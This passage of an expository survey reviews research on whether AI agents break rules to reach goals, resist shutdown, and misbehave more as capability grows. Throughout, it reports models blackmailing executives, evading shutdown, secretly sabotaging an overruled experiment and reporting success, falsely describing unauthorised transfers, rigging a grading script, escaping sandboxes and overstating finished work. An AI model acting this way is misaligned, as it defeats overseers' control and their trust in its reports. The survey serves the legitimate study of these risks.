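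An agent might meet a locked door halfway through a long task. The persona account suggests that it would stop and ask for the key if it were playing a conscientious employee, while Yudkowsky and Soares's claim suggests that it would look for a way in if training had mainly taught it to finish. Rewards can also turn the first kind of agent into the second, because an agent repeatedly rewarded for forcing locks is learning to play an employee who forces them.

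## Do current AI agents break rules when it helps them reach a goal?

Several research groups have given AI agents a job, a rule and a shortcut that breaks the rule, then watched what the agents did. An agent that takes the shortcut because it helps with the job is doing, on a small scale, what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. But agents can take shortcuts for other reasons, and the experiments that drew the most attention made it hard to tell why an agent had taken one.

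### What would count as evidence

The instrumental convergence thesis is about actions agents take because they help achieve the agents' goals. To test it, an experimenter has to change how useful an action is, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent takes the action more or less often. A single alarming transcript can't show whether the agent took an action because it was useful.

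Unclear instructions can produce behaviour that looks like self-preservation. *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (Kroiz, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which DeepSeek R1 read that its developers would retrain it instead of deploying it if it scored above 50% in arithmetic. It could score nearly 100%, but in about 60% of runs it scored 50% or less. In its reasoning, R1 often quoted a sentence saying that the developers wanted to find out whether they could deploy it, and concluded that they were asking for a low score. When the researchers removed that sentence and made the rule look less like an instruction, R1 scored low in only 4% to 7% of runs, close to its rate of honest mistakes. OpenAI's o3 scored low in 32% of runs before these changes and in none afterwards.

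A model may also respond to a scenario as if it were fiction. If the company emails in the scenario read like a thriller, a model trained to predict text may do what the AI in a thriller would do.

Serious misbehaviour is also rare enough to cause a statistical problem. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that its first tests typically produced none, so the researchers had to change the tests until some appeared. They believe this practice is common in the field, and it can mislead. Suppose a researcher writes 20 versions of a scenario in which someone threatens to replace the model, runs each version 20 times, and the true rate of sabotage is 5% in all of them. The version with the most sabotage will probably show at least three cases, or 15%, by chance. If the researcher then removes the threat from that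 version and runs it again, the rate will probably fall back towards 5% even if the threat had no effect, and it will look as if the threat had tripled the rate.

Even a well-controlled result would support only part of Bostrom's thesis. It could show that agents break rules when doing so helps with their task, but not that agents with very different final goals all seek the same things.

### Seven workplace dilemmas

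*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) is the most careful test so far. It tested ten AI models on seven tasks that a company might give a remote assistant. In one, a team is about to run out of cloud computing credits. The official procedure is to scale down services and request an extension, but the agent also has a tool that can take credits from another team, though doing so requires the finance department's approval. In other tasks the agent can borrow an account it has no right to use, override a maintenance freeze, or interfere with the controls that are about to shut down its machine. The prompt never mentions the shortcut, so the agent has to find it among the files and tools.

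Each task had eight variants. Ten models did every variant of every task three times, for 210 runs per variant and 1,680 in all. A program checked what had changed on the computer to decide whether an agent had taken the shortcut, so the result didn't depend on how the model explained itself. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), including two that the program couldn't score properly and the researchers added by hand.

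| Variant | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route works | 4 |
| As baseline, but with monitoring | 6 |
| As baseline, but the policy is vague | 14 |
| As baseline, but success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical and described in existential terms | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless for the task | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

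(The paper gives the counts for the baseline and the blocked route. The others follow from the differences it reports and the total.)

Blocking the route had by far the largest effect, raising the rate of rule-breaking from 1.9% to 17.6%. The rule was the same in both variants, but in the blocked one, agents could only finish the job by breaking it. This is good evidence that agents sometimes break rules because it is useful. Still, in more than four out of five blocked runs, the agent didn't take the shortcut. Some of those agents may have been willing but unable, since the researchers note that getting round the block took some ability.

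Usefulness also mattered when the shortcut was permitted. Models used it in 17 runs when it was useful and in 1 when it was useless, a drop of 7.6 percentage points, so they don't simply use whatever tool they find. This comparison doesn't measure willingness to break rules, because no rule prohibited the shortcut.

Telling agents that success was critical made no difference, but the official route still worked in those runs. Across all the variants where it worked, agents completed the task about 99% of the time, so the shortcut could barely improve their chances. The result is therefore only weak evidence that agents don't care much about succeeding. Higher stakes should matter most when the official route is blocked, and the study didn't test that combination.

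The cases were concentrated in a few models and tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, and together they account for 66.3% of all cases. The other eight models took it in 2.2% of their runs, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never did. Three of the seven tasks produced 85% of the cases. A model's training evidently strongly affects how it responds to a useful shortcut, since a pressure that worked equally on every goal-directed system would not produce such differences between models.

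### Cutting corners for the user

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also examined what the agents did and wrote in the 86 cases, using three AI models to help classify them. In 83, they found evidence that the agent took the shortcut to complete the task. The other three seem to be scoring errors, and in two of them Claude Sonnet 4.6 had declined to tamper with anything. In 74 of the 83, the agent tried the official route first. In 69, it opened a document stating the rule before breaking it, and in 78, it linked the shortcut to the task in its own messages.

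In two runs of the cloud credits task, the agents followed the official procedure and were still 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort out the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall, explained that the transfer needed approval, and left the job unfinished.

The agents were trying to do what the user had asked, and they broke a rule when the approved way failed. This is why the researchers find that usefulness played a role in the rule-breaking but see no sign of coherent planning against users. An agent with a hidden goal of its own would have less reason to try the approved way first, unless it was trying to look compliant.

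More worryingly, some of the final reports were false. One Gemini model described an unauthorised transfer as approved by finance. Another reported that it had left the shutdown controls alone when it had changed them. The researchers don't treat this as proof of deliberate deception, since models also make mistakes when they summarise their work, but a false report can mislead its reader either way.

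In a small follow-up, the researchers ran the two Gemini models again on the three worst tasks with the official route blocked. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A general reminder about policy, a specific statement of the rule in the prompt, and an approved way to report being stuck each reduced this to 4 of 18. With the general reminder, Gemini 3.1 Pro never took the shortcut, while Gemini 3 Flash took it in 4 of its 9 runs. In one of the remaining cases, the agent reported that it was blocked, but only after overriding the maintenance freeze and finishing the deployment.

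### Blackmail and the thriller problem

These rates are much lower than the ones that made headlines a year earlier. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put 16 models from several companies in charge of a fictional firm's email. Each model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that day (Chin, 2026, *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*). Several models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown. Telling them not to blackmail anyone reduced this but didn't end it. Anthropic had deliberately removed less harmful options, and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

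The results of one version of the experiment fit the instrumental convergence thesis badly. Anthropic gave the models no particular goal and told each one that its replacement had exactly the same goals as it did. Most models still resorted to blackmail. Under Bostrom's argument, an agent has little reason to protect itself if something else will pursue its goal just as well. Some models doubted that the replacement really shared their goals, which would give them a reason to protect themselves. Others asserted that self-preservation was critical or invented an ethical rule that allowed it. Anthropic thought the explanation was probably a mixture of a wish to survive, bad reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

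Anthropic researchers have since favoured another explanation. According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any examples of an agent using tools. In this account, the model treated the email scenario as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned from fiction about how AIs behave. In a related scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude.

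The researchers tested whether the model was following a script from stories it had read. They trained it further on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have and on stories about AIs behaving well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail, which supports the script explanation. The result doesn't rule out that the model used blackmail because it helped reach a goal, since the AI in the script also blackmails people for a reason. But if the behaviour depends on which stories a model has read, a high rate in one dramatic scenario is weak evidence of what agents generally do when a harmful act would help them.

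Low rates need the same caution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmails anyone in this test, partly because Anthropic trained it on similar scenarios. In scenarios unlike the ones it was trained on, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

### The shutdown tests

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, used a plainer set-up. Its researchers, Schlatter and colleagues, gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. An instruction that shutdown took priority over literally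 everything else brought Grok 4 down to 2%. (Chin gives a figure of about 90% for Grok 4 under a strengthened instruction. Palisade varied both the wording and the position of the instruction, which may explain the difference.)

Two researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about what to do. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and used a strict standard, under which doing anything other than requesting the next problem counted as failing to comply. They ran each version 1,000 times:

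| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was facing | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| A shutdown warning during the task | 7% |
| The same, after an instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| The same, after an instruction that shutdown comes before the task | 100% |
| The same, with the model also due to be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| A request to shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. Gemini's reasoning helps to explain the earlier failures. In 89% of the runs where it was told to allow shutdown but didn't comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the warning was part of the puzzle. In the comments below the post, one of the authors compares this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. Most players will assume that they have to find a clever way to take it.

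The model showed no strong drive to survive when it faced being wiped, a situation in which such a drive would have appeared. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the test mainly reveals a risk of accidents caused by unclear instructions, though they don't rule out that the model mildly prefers to stay on.

But the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't require such a drive, as Russell's coffee robot shows. Like the robot, Gemini had a reason to resist shutdown only until it finished its task, and it accepted shutdown afterwards. One commenter made this objection, arguing that the models recognized that shutdown would interfere with their task, but gave priority to explicit instructions when they had them.

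The author replied that there are two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt the task the model has just been given. In the general kind, training has left the model inclined to preserve itself in any situation. The author thinks the narrow kind is fairly easy to fix, because if a model takes its goals from its instructions, people can instruct it never to do anything its creators would object to if they fully understood it. The commenter doubted this, because an agent that concludes in every task that shutdown would get in its way will behave much like one with a permanent drive to preserve itself, and because nobody can list every harmful shortcut in advance.

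They disagree about whether one broad instruction can replace many specific ones. In the Gemini follow-up by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, a general reminder was enough for one model but not for the other. In any case, a rule is a weak safeguard if it works only when spelled out perfectly.

### Swapping roles and adding pressure

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* tries to avoid the problem of conflicting instructions. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) showed 23 models the test scores of a system in use and a slightly better candidate to replace it, then asked for a recommendation. Each model judged the same 1,000 pairs twice, once as the system in use and once as the candidate. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when playing that system but replacing it when playing the candidate.

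More than half of the models did this in over 40% of cases. The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4. The bias was strongest when the candidate was less than two percentage points better than the old system. Models playing the old system brought up the cost and risk of switching, though nobody had mentioned either. When playing the candidate, they dismissed the same concerns.

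Chance alone doesn't explain this. A model that tossed a coin each time would reverse itself in its own favour in 25% of cases, but it would reverse itself the other way just as often, and models hardly ever did that. A better alternative explanation is that models argue for whichever side they are assigned, as a lawyer would. The set-up also gave them no further goal that survival would serve. If they had worked out that survival is useful, more reasoning should have strengthened the bias, but it weakened it. In OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, the bias fell from 69.8% with little reasoning to 37.9% with a lot. The study is therefore weak evidence for instrumental convergence, but it is good evidence that a model's role can distort its advice, which is a sound reason not to let AI systems decide on their own replacement.

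*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a task, a safe tool and a harmful tool, and explicitly warned them not to use the harmful one. The safe tool always failed with an error. The agents then received increasingly urgent messages to finish, for example because time or money was running out. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.0% on the benchmark's measure of how readily models choose the harmful tool.

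That rate is far above the 17.6% in the blocked workplace tasks, partly because the agent gets many chances to give in. The benchmark has up to twelve messages for each kind of pressure, and a run ends as soon as the agent uses the harmful tool. If an agent had a 10% chance of giving in after each of twelve messages, it would have about a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of giving in at some point.

The tools' names mattered as well as their usefulness. When the researchers gave the harmful tools harmless-sounding names, o4-mini's score rose from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the tools did the same things and came with the same warnings about their consequences. The model had apparently been avoiding tools that sounded bad, while paying less attention to what they did.

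### How much usefulness explains

More realistic tests tend to find lower rates. Hopman and colleagues (2026) built realistic scenarios in which an agent could protect itself, acquire resources or guard its goals. According to Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, the agents rarely schemed, but were very sensitive to short prompt additions that encouraged them to act independently. The two studies' rates aren't directly comparable, because Hopman and colleagues looked for agents secretly pursuing goals that nobody had given them, while the workplace study counted shortcuts whether or not the agent hid them.

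Järviniemi and colleagues estimated how much of the misbehaviour comes from incentives. They built 11 scenarios and varied 12 features of them independently and at random, collecting more than 600,000 responses from 23 models. Six of the features were strategic, meaning that they changed whether misbehaviour would serve the model's goals. They included whether the model had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted, and whether someone was threatening to replace it. The other six included the date, irrelevant text and general instructions about how to behave. The researchers then fitted the equation

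odds of misbehaviour = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂),

where b sets the starting level and each c is the effect of one feature. A feature with effect c multiplies the odds by eᶜ.

Having a stated goal and being in conflict with people each multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by roughly 1.5. Either one would raise a 10% rate of misbehaviour to about 14%. Instructions not to do things people would disapprove of mattered about as much. The strategic features explained about half of the variation in behaviour, and the other features explained the rest. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, which summarises the work, concludes that models act somewhat as if they were pursuing goals at odds with their users.

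The half-and-half split depends on which 12 features the researchers chose, as they acknowledge. If they had included a few more kinds of instruction, the strategic share might well have been smaller. The finding that incentives matter at all is more reliable, because the researchers changed each feature at random and tested their scenarios on random combinations of features, which guards against the statistical trap described earlier. It is also unclear why a conflict has this effect. A model may have the goal of winning the conflict, or the conflict may simply draw its attention to the forbidden option.

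### From broken rules to catastrophe

Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that some future ones probably will too unless developers intervene. But he denies that this is good evidence that future systems will resist shutdown when it is needed to stop them from causing a catastrophe, which is the claim that matters most to arguments about existential risk.

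Thorstad raises four objections to the Palisade study. It is a single study of a single task, and nothing in that task would have caused serious harm. Once the prompt told models to accept shutdown, nearly all the resistance came from Grok 4, one of the 13 models. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also removed the resistance in the models they tested by giving clearer instructions.

The point about harm is the most important. An agent that moves another team's credits to keep a service running may still refuse to do anything that would hurt people, just as an employee who pads an expense claim may be incapable of violence. Most of the experiments described here don't test for this refusal. The complaint that there is only one study is weaker now, because the workplace and UK AISI studies used different methods and both found that agents respond to incentives, though neither found them doing so on a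 scale close to catastrophe.

There is also some evidence of agents secretly acting against their users. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for failures in simulated workplaces. In one scenario, an AI research agent has objected to an experiment and its team has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one transcript, it reasoned that if it cancelled the job openly, its colleagues would notice and restart it, so it secretly made the experiment do nothing and reported a success. This is much closer to planning against users than anything in the workplace tasks.

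The researchers were also searching for this result when they found it, and they adjusted the scenario partly by testing it on this same model. The scenario gave the agent two months of history on the project and a strong objection to defend. Only one of the eleven other models interfered secretly, in one run out of 20, though most sometimes interfered openly. Lynch and colleagues present such cases as early warnings and caution against using the rates to rank models.

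After a maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected code from an autonomous agent, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Nobody had set this up as a test, so it shows that coercion in pursuit of a goal can happen in ordinary use, though a single incident can't show how often.

Those who take rare cases seriously can point out that companies run agents an enormous number of times. If an agent has a probability q of doing something on each task, the chance that it happens at least once in N tasks is

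1 − (1 − q)ᴺ.

Tests of the usual size would almost certainly miss a behavior that occurs on average once in a million tasks. Even a test of a million tasks would have only about a 63% chance of catching it. If an agent breaks no rules in 1,000 runs, its true rate of rule-breaking could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 3,000 cases per million tasks.

This arithmetic gives strong reason to expect a steady stream of incidents, some of them expensive. It supports the claim about catastrophe only if a single incident could be catastrophic. Three thousand unauthorised transfers of cloud credits are a large accounting problem, but someone can usually reverse them. An agent that permanently escaped human control could be catastrophic, but to escape, it would have to keep breaking rules over many steps while people tried to stop it. The workplace tasks were short,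 and the agents that broke rules in them mostly did so once, to finish the job.

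## Do more capable models misbehave more often?

If capability and bad behaviour were statistically independent, knowing how capable a model is wouldn't help predict how badly it behaves. To check this, researchers can test many models on both ability and behaviour and see whether the scores are correlated.

### Forty models compared

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, the tests of general knowledge and difficult science also used in the hot mess study. To measure behaviour, they had each model make 100 decisions in fictional scenarios from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study and counted how often it blackmailed someone or leaked information. Mistral Large did so in 85% of its decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%.

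They then calculated a rank correlation. This means listing the models in order of capability, listing them again in order of safety, and comparing the two lists. If d is the difference between a model's two positions and n is the number of models, then (as long as no models tie)

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The result is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For four models in opposite orders, the ranks differ by 3, 1, 1 and 3, so Σd² is 20 and ρ = 1 − 120/60 = −1.

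Among 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, the correlation between capability and safe behaviour was −0.44, so the more capable models tended to blackmail and leak more. When the researchers added 19 other models in July 2026, the correlation weakened to −0.16 for all 40, and it was +0.07 for the 19 added models alone.

To check how much these figures depend on which models were on the list, the researchers repeatedly drew a new list of the same length at random from the old one, so that some models appeared more than once and others not at all, and recalculated the correlation each time. 95% of the results fell between −0.85 and +0.09 for the 21 models, and between −0.54 and +0.22 for the 40. The data are compatible with either a fairly strong tendency for more capable models to behave worse in these scenarios or no tendency at all, but they count against a strong tendency for more capable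 models to behave better.

A small sample of models had already misled the same researchers once. With seven models, two of the safety benchmarks they were studying had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested that models scoring higher on one tended to score lower on the other. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. About a quarter of random seven-model samples from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

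The answer also depends on what counts as behaving well. Wang and colleagues tested whether models refused harmful requests that came with a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get around refusals. They also measured how well the models handled ordinary customer-service tasks for a shop, to compare with the safety scores.

| Correlation of capability with | Original models | Larger list |
|---|---|---|
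| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |
| Completing customer-service tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | Not tested |

Capability predicted success at the shop's tasks fairly well. It was less closely related to safety, and the direction of that relation depended on the test. On the larger list, the more capable models resisted jailbreaks somewhat better but did slightly worse on blackmail and leaks.

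### The company matters more

Six companies had at least four models on the larger list, so the researchers could also look at each company separately. The correlations between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks were:

| Developer | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 |
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 5 | −0.90 |
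| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 |

The average, weighted by the number of models, is −0.14. The groups are too small to conclude that Anthropic and OpenAI know how to make stronger models safer and the others don't. Mistral's perfect −1.00 comes from only four models. Four models can come in 24 orders, two of which give a perfect correlation, positive or negative. Three of the companies had four models each, so the chance that at least one would show a perfect correlation by luck is 1 − (11/12)³, or about 23%. Nearly all of Anthropic's models were also close to a perfect safety score, so their order depends on small differences.

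Safety differs more clearly between companies than between capability levels. o3-mini, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 have similar capability scores, but they avoided blackmail and leaks in 99%, 70% and 19% of their decisions, respectively. Among 33 models from seven companies, the developer accounted for about a third of the variation in safety rank that remained after allowing for capability. Capability accounted for about 3% of the variation across the 40 models (the square of the correlation, −0.16).

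Who made a model therefore predicts its behavior in these scenarios better than how well it does on science questions. The workplace experiments described earlier are consistent with this, since two Gemini models produced most of the rule-breaking. Neither result shows what the companies did differently. Also, MMLU and GPQA measure knowledge, and a model can know a lot of chemistry without being good at operating a computer.

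### When weak models look safe

A model that can't carry out a harmful act will look harmless however inclined it is to do it. Some benchmarks count such a model's failed attempts as safe. One is AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks with several steps and was included in the audit by Wang and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B scored as the safest model on AgentHarm, and it was also one of the weakest on science questions. Its safety score doesn't distinguish refusals from failed attempts.

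In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated safe behavior from mere inability. They collected 700 moments from real sessions on Android phones, across more than 130 apps, when the next tap could be safe or unsafe. In one, a user has asked the agent to download a song, and the screen offers a paid subscription. Asking the user before paying is safe, and tapping the subscribe button is unsafe. Tapping somewhere irrelevant also avoids spending the user's money, but the researchers counted it separately, as a failure to do anything useful.

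They tested eight agents and could score 684 of the moments automatically. Four of the agents show how much the extra category changes the picture (all figures are percentages):

| Agent | Ordinary phone tasks | Safe | Unsafe | Nothing useful | Safe, out of safe and unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9 | 62.0 | 10.4 | 27.6 | 85.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 34.2 | 88.0 |
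| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8 | 15.9 | 34.8 | 49.3 | 31.4 |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7 | 19.0 | 9.5 | 71.5 | 66.7 |

AutoGLM acted unsafely slightly less often than Gemini. It avoided harm 90.5% of the time, but it made the safe choice only 19.0% of the time and mostly blundered in the other cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 were about equally good at ordinary phone tasks, but when they took a relevant action, Claude made the safe choice almost three times as often.

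Across the eight agents, performance on ordinary tasks had a Pearson correlation of 0.906 with taking any relevant action, safe or unsafe, but only 0.239 with choosing safely. With so few agents, the second figure is compatible, by a standard calculation, with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.56 to 0.81. The study is therefore better evidence that an agent can be more capable without choosing more safely than that capability and safe choices are unrelated.

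The researchers also removed the agents' screenshots in 200 cases, which made the agents much less capable without changing their learned goals. Unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, but failures to do anything useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. When the agents did take relevant actions, they were only slightly safer, with the safe share rising from about 80% to about 82%.

This problem makes weak models look better behaved than they are, so it exaggerates any tendency for capable models to misbehave. It may account for part of the −0.44 in the blackmail scenarios, but probably not all of it, because sending a threatening email takes little skill, and Wang and colleagues left out a model whose answers kept getting cut off before it could do anything.

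### Larger and smaller versions of the same model

Comparing models from one family removes some of the differences between companies. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, wrote 40 scenarios in which an agent can hit a target only by breaking a rule, and later extended the work to models from 2026. In one scenario, the agent has to invite 50 patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. MiniMax M2.7 treated the other 25 patients' results as probable typing errors, without any evidence, and overwrote them with values that qualified.

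Each scenario came in two versions, one demanding that the agent meet the target and one only stressing how much the target mattered. Four AI models judged the results. Claude Opus 4.7 never misbehaved in 80 runs, while Grok 4.20 did so in 62.8% of its runs. Two families included a larger and a smaller model:

| | Smaller model misbehaved | Larger model misbehaved | Only the larger did | Only the smaller did |
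|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (20 and 120 billion parameters) | 28.8% | 36.2% | 10 of 80 runs | 4 of 80 runs |
| Qwen3.6 (27B and Max-Preview) | 43.8% | 28.8% | 1 of 80 runs | 13 of 80 runs |

The improvement in Qwen is the more convincing of the two. If size made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 1 would occur about 0.2% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 10 to 4 about 18% of the time. These figures treat the runs as independent, which is generous because the two versions of each scenario are very similar. The larger Qwen model is also a separate commercial product, so its training may differ from the smaller model's in more than scale.

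Li and colleagues suggest that greater ability has two opposite effects, one of which is to help a model find loopholes. In a school scenario, at least 85% of students had to pass, but the true figure was 71%. The smaller gpt-oss model ran the grading script and got 71%. The larger one read the script's code, found that it could change the pass mark, and tried different marks until everyone passed. The smaller model behaved better here, but possibly only because it never read the code.

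Greater ability also helps a model see what is at stake. In a hospital scenario, a patient had severe abdominal pain and a fever, and the target was to keep test costs to $500. The smaller Qwen model ordered $450 of laboratory tests and decided that a CT scan wasn't initially needed. The larger one recognised a possible surgical emergency, ordered the scan and accepted the bad cost rating.

Both stories are plausible. According to Li and colleagues, capability amplifies whichever consideration most influences a model's plan. This explanation fits either result, so it doesn't help much in predicting the next one unless you know beforehand which consideration will have the most influence.

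Better moral judgement doesn't seem to reliably make models behave better. The researchers asked each model to rate a record of its own violations. The larger gpt-oss model condemned 26 of its 29 violations, compared with 14 of 23 for the smaller one. The larger Qwen model condemned 22 of 23, and the smaller 25 of 35. The larger model in each family was better at recognising its own misconduct, but only the larger Qwen model committed less of it than its smaller counterpart.

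Stronger reasoning may also change how models misbehave. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put ten models in ethical dilemmas and found that better reasoning shifted them from strategic deception towards openly breaking the rules. Most of the ten misbehaved in more than 65% of cases, but an AI system had rewritten the dilemmas until the conflict was sharp enough, so the rate is weak evidence of how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

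Newer versions of a model are usually more capable than older ones. Li and colleagues compared nine pairs of older and newer versions on their 40 scenarios, and the newer version misbehaved less often in five pairs and more often in four. Only two changes were clearly larger than chance would produce, and both were increases. Grok's rate of misbehaviour rose from 40.0% in version 4.1 to 62.8% in version 4.20, and GPT's rose from 6.3% in version 5.1 to 21.2% in version 5.5. Yet GPT-5.5 never took the forbidden shortcut in the workplace experiments described earlier, so a model's record on one test does not reliably predict its record on another.

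### Which models are easier to corrupt?

A model that behaves well when it is released can behave badly after someone trains it further. The model described earlier, which turned malicious after learning to write insecure code, is an example of emergent misalignment. If larger models are more prone to this, greater capability would bring a risk that tests of the original models can't detect.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions, and separately on 6,000 samples of insecure code. They then asked the models questions designed to provoke insults, stereotypes and dangerous advice, and scored the worst of ten answers to each question from 0 (harmless) to 1 (overtly harmful). The models averaged 0.07 before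 this training.

| Trained on | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Insecure code | about 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

(The figure of 0.40 follows from the average for the three models.)

The largest model misbehaved most after training on the trivia, which fits earlier research that found larger models more susceptible. But the smallest model came second, and the middle one misbehaved most after training on the code. The researchers also trained the smallest model with much gentler adjustments, so size wasn't the only difference. The results don't support a simple rule relating a model's size to how often it misbehaves.

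The largest model was also the easiest to correct. When the researchers trained it on the correct trivia answers, its score fell from 0.80 to 0.18, while the smaller models recovered less. Perhaps larger models learn more from a given set of examples, good or bad. If so, careless training would be more dangerous with larger models, but its effects would also be easier to correct.

### Is alignment keeping up?

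People who work with these models every day disagree about where the trend is heading. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak writes that models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written rules. He doesn't think alignment is improving fast enough, because people are also trusting models with more important work, and problems such as dishonesty and reward hacking remain unsolved. The graphs show his impressions rather than data.

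Ryan Greenblatt gave a gloomier account a month later in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often exaggerated what they had done, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On very hard tasks, they quite often cheated without making this clear. When he asked whether they had followed all the instructions, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't. He suspects that training rewarded them for work that looked good to the grader, and he doesn't think they were pursuing a hidden plan.

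Greenblatt's evidence is his own use of models, which he says is unusual. He gives them long, difficult tasks that are hard to check, and he finds that they behave worst near the limits of their ability. Differences in task difficulty may explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a model misbehaves on 2% of tasks that are easy for it and 20% of tasks that are hard for it, and all of the old tasks are easy for the next version. On a fixed test made up of the old hard tasks, the rate drops from 20% to 2%, but users who move on to tasks that are hard for the new version still see 20%.

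He expected progress even on tasks that are equally hard for the models of the time. He gave about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would virtually disappear. He thought they were very likely to persist on tasks where even experts struggle to check the work.

The two disagree more sharply about whether AI can help with checking. Barak thinks perhaps the most important good news is that models don't seem to scheme or collude much, since developers can then use some models to monitor others. Greenblatt found AI reviewers useful on simple cases but surprisingly gullible on others. They sometimes accepted a misleading report even after he had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for, so reviewers can miss cheating even when they aren't colluding.

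Anthropic's own assessments give some support to Barak. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures, but less aligned than its more capable Opus and Mythos models. But it also found that Mythos 5.1, one of its strongest models, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more willing to follow some instructions to say things it knew were false.

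### Models that suspect a test

A sandbox is a closed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Anthropic reported that an outside tester had seen Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that its successor, Mythos 5.2, was less likely to escape in controlled tests.

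Mythos 5.2 is more capable, so an inability to find the way out doesn't explain its result. Kovacs also reports that it is better at finding software vulnerabilities, and according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. If the tests reflect how the model would behave in real use, a developer can reduce a bad tendency while capability rises. We can't tell from this result how greater capability alone would have affected the tendency, because Anthropic may also have changed the training.

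But a model may behave better because it recognises or suspects that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

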